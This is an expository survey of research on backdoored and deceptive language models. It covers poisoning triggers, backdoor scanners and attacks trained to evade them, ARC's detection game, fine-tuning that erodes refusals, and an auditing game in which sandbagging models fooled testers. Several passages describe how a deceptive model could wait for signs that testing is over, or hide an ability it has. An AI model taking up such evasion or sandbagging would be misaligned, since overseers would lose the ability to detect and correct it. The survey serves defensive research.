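*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that one common way of planting backdoors cannot hide them cryptographically. In this kind of data poisoning, the model learns about the trigger only from examples labeled by whether they contain it. If the trained model recognizes new triggers, the training procedure must have learned the trigger condition from those examples. A defender with equally many labeled examples could run the same procedure and learn the condition too. This method therefore can't plant a condition that is too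 hard to learn, and the defender can reconstruct any condition it does plant.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers hidden in lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the number at one secret position, the backdoored models classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sets of models stayed close to 50%. The backdoored models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorized many of them without learning the rule.

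The defender in this argument has labeled examples of the trigger, which a tester looking for an unknown trigger lacks. Kaneko also tried collecting such examples with an existing tool that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked for triggers of up to eight strings that all had to appear together, though the defender often needed more examples. Most attempts failed with ten strings.

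The argument doesn't apply directly to a deceptive model, because there would be no labeled examples of when it should misbehave. But ordinary training also relies on gradient descent, which failed to learn the harder rule even from 10,000 examples of the trigger, so it seems very unlikely to produce a hidden signature check by accident.

A capable model could decide to behave well until it sees the factors of a particular enormous number, reasoning that no current tester could know them. Black-box tests would not expose this plan, even though nobody holds a key. White-box access might, since cryptography would not protect the plan inside the model.

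Other results suggest that ordinary networks already contain weaknesses that are hard to find. In the deep networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, a malicious trainer holds a key that turns any input into a very different one with almost the same output. Honestly trained networks of this class also contain such pairs of inputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can feasibly find them. The malicious trainer's main advantage is being able to find the pairs. Eggen and colleagues similarly argue that any trained classifier has internal directions separating its categories, and that an attacker can exploit these without adding anything new to the network.

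These backdoors are weaknesses that someone else could exploit, which is different from a network misbehaving in pursuit of its own goal. But they undermine the hope that a skilled enough tester who can read every weight could always rule out hidden behavior. How often ordinary training hides behavior that well is an empirical question outside the scope of the theorems.

### What scanners catch

Researchers have built scanners that search language models for backdoors, and some work well on the kinds of backdoor they were designed to find. A scanner's results on clean models matter as much as its results on backdoored ones, but Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all defenses have been evaluated only on backdoored models, with no report of how often they raise false alarms.

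Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorize training examples. It samples text from the suspect model, looks for recurring strings that might come from poisoned examples, and ranks them by their effects on the model's outputs and attention. It works without advance information about the trigger or the bad behavior. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It was also tested on six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code, where the output varies, and found a working trigger in most but not all of them.

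Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 21%. Even if it were 5%, and one model in 100 had such a backdoor, only about 15% of flagged models would be backdoored. A clean scan is more informative, since it would lower an initial 10% probability of a fixed-output backdoor to about 1.3%, assuming the detection rate holds for the model being scanned.

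*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scan that never runs the suspect model. It compares the model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, using about five clean fine-tuned versions as a baseline for normal differences. In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever answer the user suggested, right or wrong. The scan ranked "ledger" first out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words).

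The scan's top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In a separate detection test, the scan at first flagged two of six clean models as backdoored, but it flagged none after Khilar corrected for differences in the overall size of the weight changes. With only six clean models, zero false positives is still consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence.

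Khilar also tested the scan against an attacker who trained models to keep the scan's score low. The scan missed the trigger in all eight models. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't change. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each network, so a better way of combining the evidence might recover it, at least until attackers adapted again.

Detectors that work on small models may not work on larger ones. Khilar cites detectors for poisoned adapters (an adapter is a small set of weights added to a model). The detectors perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but on models with 7 billion, they scored a poisoned adapter higher than a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

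A scanner that looks for a trigger can also miss bad behavior that has none. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a publicly released trigger scanner on 18 models that poisoned data had biased across a whole task. The scanner flagged none of them and gave them a slightly lower median score than clean models. The text it extracted from each of the 18 did contain fragments of the biased content, so someone reading that text might have noticed the problem. The scanner also failed to extract the triggers of two models whose backdoors worked every time. Their training had scored only the responses, which probably did little to make them memorize the prompts containing the trigger.

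Triggers without a fixed wording are also hard to scan for. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to it. Comparing the model with a second one made that text stand out, but a scanner that depends on recurring strings would have had almost no evidence to use. A deceptive model that waits for signs that testing is over may be even harder to scan, because if nobody planted its trigger, it would have memorized no poisoned training examples.

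## Catching a backdoor at the moment it is triggered

A backdoor that nobody can find in a model's weights does no harm until its trigger arrives. The defender then has the triggering input and has to judge only that input, not the whole model. For instance, the bank with the rigged loan model could screen each application before acting on the model's answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, calls this *dynamic* detection in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. *Static* detection has to judge a model without a specific input.

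Goldwasser and colleagues, who proved that static detection can be infeasible, also proposed a defense that runs when the model is used. It averages the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input, so that a trigger made by a small change no longer decides the outcome. This only works for models whose answers vary smoothly with their inputs. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies what a defender can do without that assumption.

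### The game

An attacker and a defender play a game that uses a class of functions, each of which returns yes or no for every input. One such class is all the loan-approval rules that a certain kind of program can express.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
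3. The attacker chooses a modified function from the same class. It must give the opposite answer on the trigger, and it may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives the original function with a fresh random input, or the modified function with the trigger.
5. The defender says whether the input is a trigger.

The defender has white-box access to the function they receive and can run it on random inputs, but they never see the other function. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

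### Why the trigger has to be random

To show why the trigger must be random, Christiano and colleagues use a class of functions that each output "yes" on exactly one input. Such a function is like a lock that opens for only one of, say, a million equally likely codes.

The rules require the attacker to choose the original lock before learning the trigger, so the trigger almost certainly doesn't open that lock. The modified lock therefore has to open for it. The defender can say "trigger" whenever the code opens the lock, and will be wrong in only about one game in a million. This strategy works even though the two locks differ on just two codes.

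If the attacker learns the trigger before choosing the original lock, they can choose an original that opens for the trigger and a modified lock that opens for some other random code. The modification then removes an existing special case at the trigger instead of adding one. The defender gets a lock and a code that doesn't open it, which is also what they would get if nothing had been modified. With a small adjustment for coincidences, the two cases look exactly alike, so the defender can only guess and the attacker wins.

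The same trick works in other classes. An attacker who could choose the trigger freely would look for two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input where they disagree as the trigger. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the original.

### Predicting the original answer

If the defender could work out the original function's output for the input, they could compare it with the output they received. How accurately they can work it out depends on how varied the class of functions is. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this variety as the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of outputs.

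A rule that approves every loan up to some limit can approve or reject any single amount, depending on the limit. But no such rule approves $2,000 and rejects $1,000, so the class of these rules has VC dimension 1. Rules that approve amounts between two limits have VC dimension 2, because none approves $1,000 and $3,000 while rejecting $2,000. The class of locks has VC dimension 1, since no lock opens for two codes.

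For a class with VC dimension d and a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". Their proof gives explicit constants. One defense fails in at most 15dε of games, and for every defense there is an attacker who makes it fail in at least ½(d − 1)ε of them, until the failure rate reaches 50%.

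The defender draws m − 1 random inputs, along with the function's answers to them, and uses this sample to predict the answer to the input being checked. A method from the 1990s by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth does this with an error rate of at most d/m on random inputs. But if the defender has the modified function, the sample may include altered answers, which could spoil the prediction. A larger sample allows a better prediction but is more likely to include altered answers. The defender therefore sets m to about 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance of including any to at most one in five. The defender then repeats the prediction with fresh samples, and says "trigger" if most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer.

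If the VC dimension is 10 and ε is one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the prediction method's error rate is at most 0.005%. After 3,000 rounds, the chance that a quarter or more of the samples include an altered answer is at most about three in ten million. Some inputs may be hard to predict from any sample, and more rounds can't remove this source of error because every round concerns the same input. The proof bounds this error at 0.01% when the defender has the original function and 0.02% when they have the modified one. Averaged over the two cases, the overall failure rate is at most about 0.015%.

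The attacker does best with a set of d inputs for which the class contains every combination of answers. Changing the answer to one input produces another function in the class that is just as plausible as the original, so the defender can't use the other answers to work out which one changed. The two bounds below still use an ε of one in a million.

| VC dimension | Defense fails at most | Worst attacker makes any defense fail at least |
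|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015% | 0.00045% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 15% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 5% |
| 7 billion | 50% | 50% |

The last row applies to language models because, according to the Alignment Research Center, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the guarantee is better than a coin flip only if the modified model differs from the original on fewer than one input in 210 billion. These are worst-case figures. Neural networks usually learn from far fewer examples than VC theory suggests they need, and a defense that relies on learning would benefit from this too.

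Christiano and colleagues also analyze a defense that picks a random function similar to the one received and checks whether the two give the same answer. The guarantee is slightly weaker, but the defender needs only one such function instead of thousands of rounds of learning. They consider this approach more promising for real backdoors.

### Defenders with limited computing power

The prediction method above takes exponential time, so a real defender would need a faster one. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions instead. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough.

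Some classes of functions are easy to defend even though they are too hard to learn. In a large collection of random functions, for example, any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a modified function close to the original.

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can protect general programs, represented by the class of polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator scrambles a program without changing what it computes. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no feasible test can determine which one a scrambled version came from.

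The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, and scrambles a program that computes it. After the trigger is drawn, the attacker "punctures" the key. The punctured key still produces the correct output for every other input, but the correct output for the trigger looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key. The attacker puts this key and a hard-coded wrong output for the trigger into the modified program, then scrambles that program too.

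The defender can't detect the change, even with the complete program and the trigger, because the original and modified programs are both indistinguishable from a third program. This third program contains the punctured key and the right answer for the trigger. It computes the same function as the original, so scrambling makes those two indistinguishable. It differs from the modified program only in the hand-written answer, and the punctured key gives no feasible way to tell whether that answer is right. Anyone who had the original key could detect the change at once.

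This obstacle doesn't arise with the data poisoning that Kaneko studied, because there the attacker can't choose the modified function directly.

Decision trees are a class where defense is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 2^−k of them reach a given leaf that comes after k checks. To change the answer on the trigger and almost no other input, the attacker usually has to put the trigger in a leaf that comes after many checks. In an ordinary tree with a limited number of leaves, random inputs rarely reach such a leaf.

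The defender can therefore just count the questions an input takes. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and a 99% confidence target, the defender flags any input that takes 17 or more. The proof covers modified trees that differ from the original on fewer than one input in ten billion. Counting takes about as long as running the tree once and requires no other examples, whereas any learning algorithm would need many.

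Christiano and colleagues call such a defense *mechanistic*, because it looks at how the function arrived at its answer. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats the obvious extension of this defense to logical formulas, which is to flag any input that gives some gate a combination of values it rarely receives. His formula has a backdoor on a single input, yet on random inputs every gate receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula exposes a part that is active on almost no inputs except the trigger, so a defender might have to simplify formulas before checking them.

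A defender could also try to correct the answer without deciding whether the input is a trigger. Christiano and colleagues describe concurrent work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, in which a defender with only black-box access produces a replacement answer that is accurate on average. The efficient methods in that concurrent work apply to functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial.

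### Deceptive models as backdoored models

ARC studies backdoors partly because a deceptive model resembles a backdoored one. The original function corresponds to a model that behaves well everywhere, and the modified function to a deceptive model that behaves the same way on nearly all training inputs. The trigger corresponds to an input that the deceptive model classifies as coming from outside training. The training process plays the attacker's role, since nobody plants this trigger.

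The analogy only partly favors the defender. If the two models differed on many training inputs, training would often encounter the difference and could remove it. ARC therefore thinks it reasonable to assume that ε is small compared with 1/d, in which case a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed. But some differences may be too rare for training to remove and still too common for this guarantee to cover. For example, if a model with 7 billion parameters trains on 140 billion examples, a difference on one input in 7 billion will come up about 20 times. That may be too few to train the behavior away, and the guarantee only covers differences more than 30 times rarer than that.

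The more serious problem is that a deceptive model's trigger isn't random, because the model would decide when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. In the game, the voting defense works because new models trained on samples of the old one's answers are unlikely to learn a change at one random input. But if ordinary training made the first model deceptive, similar training could make the new ones deceptive too. They might recognize the same opportunity and give the same harmful answer, which the defender would accept. ARC also worries that methods that favor simpler or more "normal" models could favor deceptive ones, because pursuing a goal strategically is a very general way to perform well.

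A mechanistic defense might carry over better. If a defender could find the part of a network that detects when the model is not in training, they could check whether a given input activated that part, regardless of how the model acquired it. Christiano and colleagues say they lack examples of such defenses and would like to see more research on them.

ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like its scrambled circuits. Trained networks are still very hard to read, so a deceptive model's reasoning could be hidden even without such scrambling. But developers can observe the whole training process, which might help them as the secret key would help the defender in the game. ARC suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computations, and another in which the attacker may choose the trigger as long as it meets a condition that takes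 a lot of computation to check.

### Telling apart two causes of the same output

A mechanistic monitor would have to notice when a familiar output had an unfamiliar cause. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of an AI that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The AI may predict an image of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the attempt to distinguish such cases by examining what happens inside the model.

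Catching a backdoor as it is triggered might be infeasible even with full access to the model. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores this possibility through a test for prime numbers. To check whether *n* is prime, the Fermat test picks a random number *a* smaller than *n*, raises it to the power *n*, and divides the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. Primes always pass and most other numbers fail within a few tries, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of *a*.

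The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the Fermat test because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a factor of 561. A prime passes for the simpler reason that it has no smaller factors. Someone who knew only the Fermat test and used it to search for primes with some unusual property might keep finding Carmichael numbers. Similarly, an AI that searched for plans predicted to keep the diamond on camera might find plans to tamper with the cameras.

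Better tests do separate the two kinds of number. For example, 67² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only positive numbers below it whose squares do that. But nobody has an automatic way to turn the Fermat test into one of these better tests, and mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they had the better ones. Training might likewise produce a model that predicts what the cameras show without producing a way to recognize tampering.

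ARC hoped there is always an efficient way to tell sufficiently different mechanisms apart. The post reports no clear counterexample, but gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. If the claim is false, reading a model's internals may not reveal whether a plan is honest. It might not even make sense to ask whether the model intended to tamper, since in some sense it wouldn't "know" the difference between tampering and an honest plan. One fallback is to make the cameras so hard to fool that tampering is harder than guarding the diamond.

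Deciding what counts as a different mechanism is also difficult. If the monitor is too sensitive, it will raise an alarm whenever an honest guard stops a new kind of burglary. If it is too lenient, it may miss a deceptive model. The code reviewer that reports flaws during testing and lets some through after release may do both for the same reason, which is that each best serves its goal. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommends a series of posts on such problems by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher.

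*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested detectors that flag inputs on which a model's internal features differ substantially from those in training. The detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks but not on others.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has turned to more basic theoretical questions. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) concerns reversible circuits, which scramble strings of bits in a way that can be undone. A circuit on 30 bits has about one million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the outputs for those inputs behaved like random strings, about 1,000 of them would also end in ten zeros. It would be a striking coincidence if none did, and ARC conjectures that whenever this happens, there is a reason that an efficient program can check.

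Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center has concentrated on predicting a network's outputs more accurately than random sampling does, as its *Competing with sampling* explains. A method like this could estimate how often a model fails on a rare trigger without waiting for the trigger to appear in a test. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reports a method that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights without running them. It calculates the statistics of each layer from those of the layer before. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling. Hilton describes this as part of the "base case" and expects trained networks to be much more difficult.

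Mechanistic anomaly detection is mostly on hold. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), nobody has stated it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC now plans to watch networks as they train and record each new structure as it forms, because a finished network could in principle be too scrambled to analyze.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that everything a network does very likely has a good explanation, but he thinks the chance that finding it is not much harder than training the network is below 50%. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

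## Models that answer alike until the next training step

In every backdoor described so far, the trigger is an input, but further training can also act as a trigger. Companies often *fine-tune* the models they buy or download (train them further on their own data), and developers keep updating models after release. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models can give the same answer to every possible question and still behave very differently after one small training step.

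Their definitions start from a list of forbidden pairs, each a question and an answer the model must not give. One pair might be a request for help building a bomb and a set of working instructions. A model is *statically aligned* if it gives none of the forbidden answers now. It is *robust to an update* if it still gives none after one step of gradient descent on a particular set of examples. Such a step computes how the error on those examples would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

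A black-box tester could in principle check static alignment by asking every question on the list, but no amount of questioning can establish that this alignment is robust to an update.

### Different weights for the same function

Suppose the last two layers of a network multiply their input x by a matrix W1 and then by a matrix W2. Take any invertible matrix A, and replace W1 with A·W1 and W2 with W2·A⁻¹. The new output is

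W2·A⁻¹·A·W1·x = W2·W1·x,

which is the old output. The total variation distance between the two networks' answers is exactly zero on every input, so the best possible test is right half the time after any number of queries. Seeing the probabilities behind each answer doesn't help, because those are the same too.

The two networks can respond differently to training because the change in each layer depends on the weights in the other. A network with one neuron, which multiplies its input by w1 and then by w2, is enough to show this. The first network has w1 = w2 = 1. The second uses A = 0.1, which gives w1 = 0.1 and w2 = 10. Both output their input unchanged. Suppose outputs of 5 or more are forbidden for the input 3. Both networks output 3, so both are statically aligned.

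We now train each network for one step on a harmless example whose input is 1 and whose correct answer is 1.1. Both networks answer 1, which is 0.1 too low. With squared error and a step size of 0.1, w1 rises by 0.1 × 0.1 × w2, and w2 rises by 0.1 × 0.1 × w1.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 10 |
| Answer to 3 before | 3 | 3 |
| Weights after | 1.01 and 1.01 | 0.2 and 10.001 |
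| Answer to 3 after | 3.06 | 6.00 |

The second network now gives a forbidden answer, although the example had nothing to do with the input 3.

With one hidden neuron, rewriting the weights can only exaggerate the change that training was already making. Bakman and colleagues prove that with two hidden neurons, for almost any set of training examples, some choice of A makes the updated network give a chosen forbidden answer to a chosen question. The network must have some error on the examples, since otherwise the training step changes nothing. The proof also excludes a few coincidental alignments between the examples and the question, and it assumes that only the last two layers are trained.

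Their definition of robustness is stricter than the proof needs, because it requires a model to withstand a training step of any size. After a step 30 times larger, even the first network would give an answer above 5 for the input 3. The proof uses one fixed step size, which is closer to what a customer cares about.

Large language models have the same kind of freedom in their weights. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, describe pairs of matrices inside each attention layer, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. One matrix in a pair can be multiplied by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse without changing the output. Where a nonlinear function separates two layers, fewer such changes preserve the output. *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) uses this kind of freedom to speed up training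 by moving a network to equivalent weights with larger gradients.

A second theorem shows that if the hidden layer has more than m + 1 neurons, one update can produce m chosen forbidden answers at once, again barring coincidences. A layer of 1,000 neurons could therefore hide 998 forbidden answers. This works because each forbidden answer adds one equation that A has to satisfy, and each hidden neuron adds an unknown.

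Bakman and colleagues summarize this by saying that hidden misbehavior can grow linearly with a model's surplus parameters. The formal conditions are slightly stricter, because they also require the m questions to be linearly independent when they reach these layers, so the number of values entering the layers has to grow too. If that number and the number of neurons both double, the model can hide twice as many forbidden answers but has about four times as many weights in those layers.

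### One update in real language models

Bakman and colleagues made fragile versions of two openly available chat models, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral's Mistral-7B. They tested the original and fragile models before and after a single training step on 32 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers.

The safety test, AdvBench, has about 500 harmful requests, and another model judged whether each response was safe. TriviaQA tests honesty with general-knowledge questions. The privacy test uses questions about invented authors whose details the model is supposed to have forgotten, and a score of 1 means the model reveals them.

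| Model | Safe responses | Correct trivia answers | Privacy leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5% → 97.3% | 58.8% → 58.2% | 0 → 0 |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4% → 8.5% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 0 → 1 |
| Mistral, original | 85.2% → 80.9% | 63.5% → 67.2% | 0.125 → 0.15 |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% → 4.4% | 61.4% → 12.6% | 0 → 1 |

A customer who chose between the two Mistral models by their safety scores before the update would have picked the fragile one.

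The privacy result does not come from a general breakdown, since the fragile models' knowledge of real authors and world facts hardly changed. The trivia result is harder to interpret, because a model that has started to lie and one that has lost its knowledge would both score badly.

Training on some data other than the original 32 examples also made the fragile models less safe. After one step on different Alpaca examples, 9.4% of the fragile Llama's responses were safe, and after one step on Dolly, another collection of instructions, 22.3% were. One step on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, left the rate at 92.3%. Longer training on the original examples did not make the model safe again, and after 200 steps only 18.5% of its responses were safe.

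To test the second theorem, Bakman and colleagues trained adapters of different sizes for Llama and counted how many random strings the model could conceal until an update. The number grew roughly in line with the adapter's size. They used only one model, so the experiment doesn't directly compare small models with large ones.

Unlike the rewritten networks in the theorem, the fragile language models do not behave exactly like the originals. Their scores before the update differ by a few points, and a thorough enough black-box test might find questions that distinguish them. Bakman and colleagues accept this but argue that a model could be made to pass any fixed benchmark.

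### Whether ordinary training produces fragile models

A more serious objection is that these models failed because someone built them to fail. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever produces models this fragile. Their theorems can't settle the question, because they prove only that fragile weights exist among the weights that compute the same function.

In simple networks, ordinary training tends to avoid the kind of fragility in the one-neuron example. The squares of the weights are equal in the first network and differ by about 100 in the second. Zhao and colleagues explain that gradient descent with very small steps keeps this difference constant, and that large steps tend to shrink it. A network whose layers start out balanced is therefore unlikely to become as unbalanced as the second through ordinary training. The original Llama's scores also suggest that one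 harmless training step usually has little effect.

Many steps of training on harmless data can greatly weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight released chat models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters on ordinary data, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Most runs used adapters and 1,600 examples. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 34% to 59% after training on everyday instructions or coding exercises. When they trained all of its weights, it complied with 84%.

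The type of data made a large difference. Training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 adapter runs on the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. Math problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, though the math problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after training on the same math problems. Cao and colleagues did not find this, so the training recipe probably matters too.

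A little fine-tuning can also weaken refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with models trained to refuse almost every harmful request. After being fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, some gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7% of such requests, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

This erosion doesn't look like a concealed plan. Cao and colleagues trained probes on the original models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models. At the last position before the answer, the probes' scores for harmful requests had shifted toward harmless, most of all in the models that had become most compliant. The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but were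 less likely to refuse them. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples restored refusal, which also suggests that the distinction had survived.

The objection therefore succeeds against the idea that ordinary models are one step from disaster, but it gives much less reason to rely on a safety test done before fine-tuning. A customer who trains a released model on a few thousand everyday instructions can't assume that its earlier refusal rate still holds, even if no one tampered with the model.

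### What further access reveals

A tester who can train the models can easily see the hidden difference. After one training step on Alpaca, the original Llama responds safely to 97.3% of the AdvBench requests and the fragile one to 8.5%. The total variation distance between their responses to a randomly chosen request is then at least 0.888, so a tester who knew these rates could tell the models apart with one question about 94% of the time. Before the step, the same test would have been right about 51% of the time.

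A trial update is evidence only about similar updates. A tester who fine-tuned the fragile Llama on math problems would have passed it. In another fragile version, designed for steps ten times larger, a math step did set off the misbehavior, raising the average AdvBench harm score from 1.03 to 4.85 on a five-point scale. Testers should therefore vary the size of the step as well as the data. They should also repeat the trial, because Cao and colleagues found that rerunning the same fine-tuning with a different random seed could change harmful compliance by up to 26 points. Testing the customer's final model avoids this guesswork, but someone has to repeat the test after every update, and each test can still miss rare failures.

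With white-box access, a tester can inspect gradients without applying the update. In the one-neuron example, the gradients for the two weights are −0.1 and −0.1 in the first network, and −1 and −0.01 in the second. The tester can use these gradients to calculate how a proposed step would change the answer to any question, but still has to think of the right question.

Gradients are less informative about long training runs. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove that training can start in a direction that barely affects safety and then curve into one that degrades it. Under their assumptions, the loss of alignment early on grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, a rate at which doubling the time multiplies the loss by 16. Inspecting the gradients at the start would miss almost all of this decline.

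In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusal, compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after an eighth of the training, when a fourth-power law would predict almost no change. The theorem concerns the probability of ideal answers near the starting point, so the two results can both be right, but the law is a poor guide to how soon refusals will fail. Gradients weren't useful for identifying the dangerous data either. Guo and colleagues found that the examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety, those that conflicted least, and random ones all broke refusal to a similar degree.

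A customer can also remove fragility caused by rewritten weights. Rebalancing the second network so that both weights equal 1 turns it into the first without changing any answer. Zhao and colleagues describe standard forms for several kinds of network, and training methods that treat equivalent networks alike. These methods might not help with the fragile language models, because those models are not rewritten copies of the originals.

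Restricting the update gives the strongest guarantee. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute a region around a model's current weights in which every setting of the weights meets a stated requirement. If training moves the weights outside the region, the method moves them back to the region's edge. In the one-neuron example, the owner of the second network could keep w1 between 0.09 and 0.11 and w2 between 9 and 11. The answer to 3 could then never exceed 3.63, whatever the training data. The harmless step that produced 6.00 would instead give 3.30.

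This protects even a network deliberately made fragile, but it is hard to extend to large models. The bounds become looser as networks get deeper, and the early layers may have almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on small classifiers that use a language model's representation of a text, not on chat models. Their guarantee also concerns average performance, such as accuracy on an earlier task, so an updated model could satisfy it and still give a forbidden answer to a rare question.

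## The UK government's game for detecting sandbagging

A model that sandbags still has the ability it conceals, so a tester who can train it further may be able to bring that ability out, just as further training can bring out hidden misbehavior. The UK's AI Security Institute tried further training and other methods in a contest it ran with the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team of testers could not reliably tell sandbagging models from benign ones.

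### How the game worked

A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. The sandbaggers were *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw to try out detection methods. Each performed poorly unless its prompt contained a password.

The password let the red team prove that a model had the skill it was hiding. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The gain had to be repeatable and statistically significant over 100 questions, and the password could not contain any help with the task. A benign model could score no more than five points below the public model it came from, because a larger loss might mean that a skill had been locked by accident. A referee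 also checked benign models for signs of malice.

The red team could give any model odd habits to mislead the blue team, but could not train models to defeat white-box detectors. The blue team had the models' weights and could change their prompts. It also had one model it knew to be benign, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the "8B model" below). It was not allowed to compare the five models with one another or try to work out which public models they came from, because a real evaluator often has only one unfamiliar model to judge.

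In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could use black-box methods and probes. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to assign every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%. It also needed the referee to rate the evidence behind each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

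The red team made both sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The benign models came from other public models. The last two columns give the blue team's probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated the 8B model on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger that failed hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
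| Baobab | Benign, with a habit of using double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, the 8B model padded to 73 billion parameters | 95% | 95% |

The blue team lost both phases. In the first, it classified only Oak correctly. It accused all three benign models of sandbagging and wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. In the second, it classified Cedar and Maple correctly but wrongly cleared Oak.

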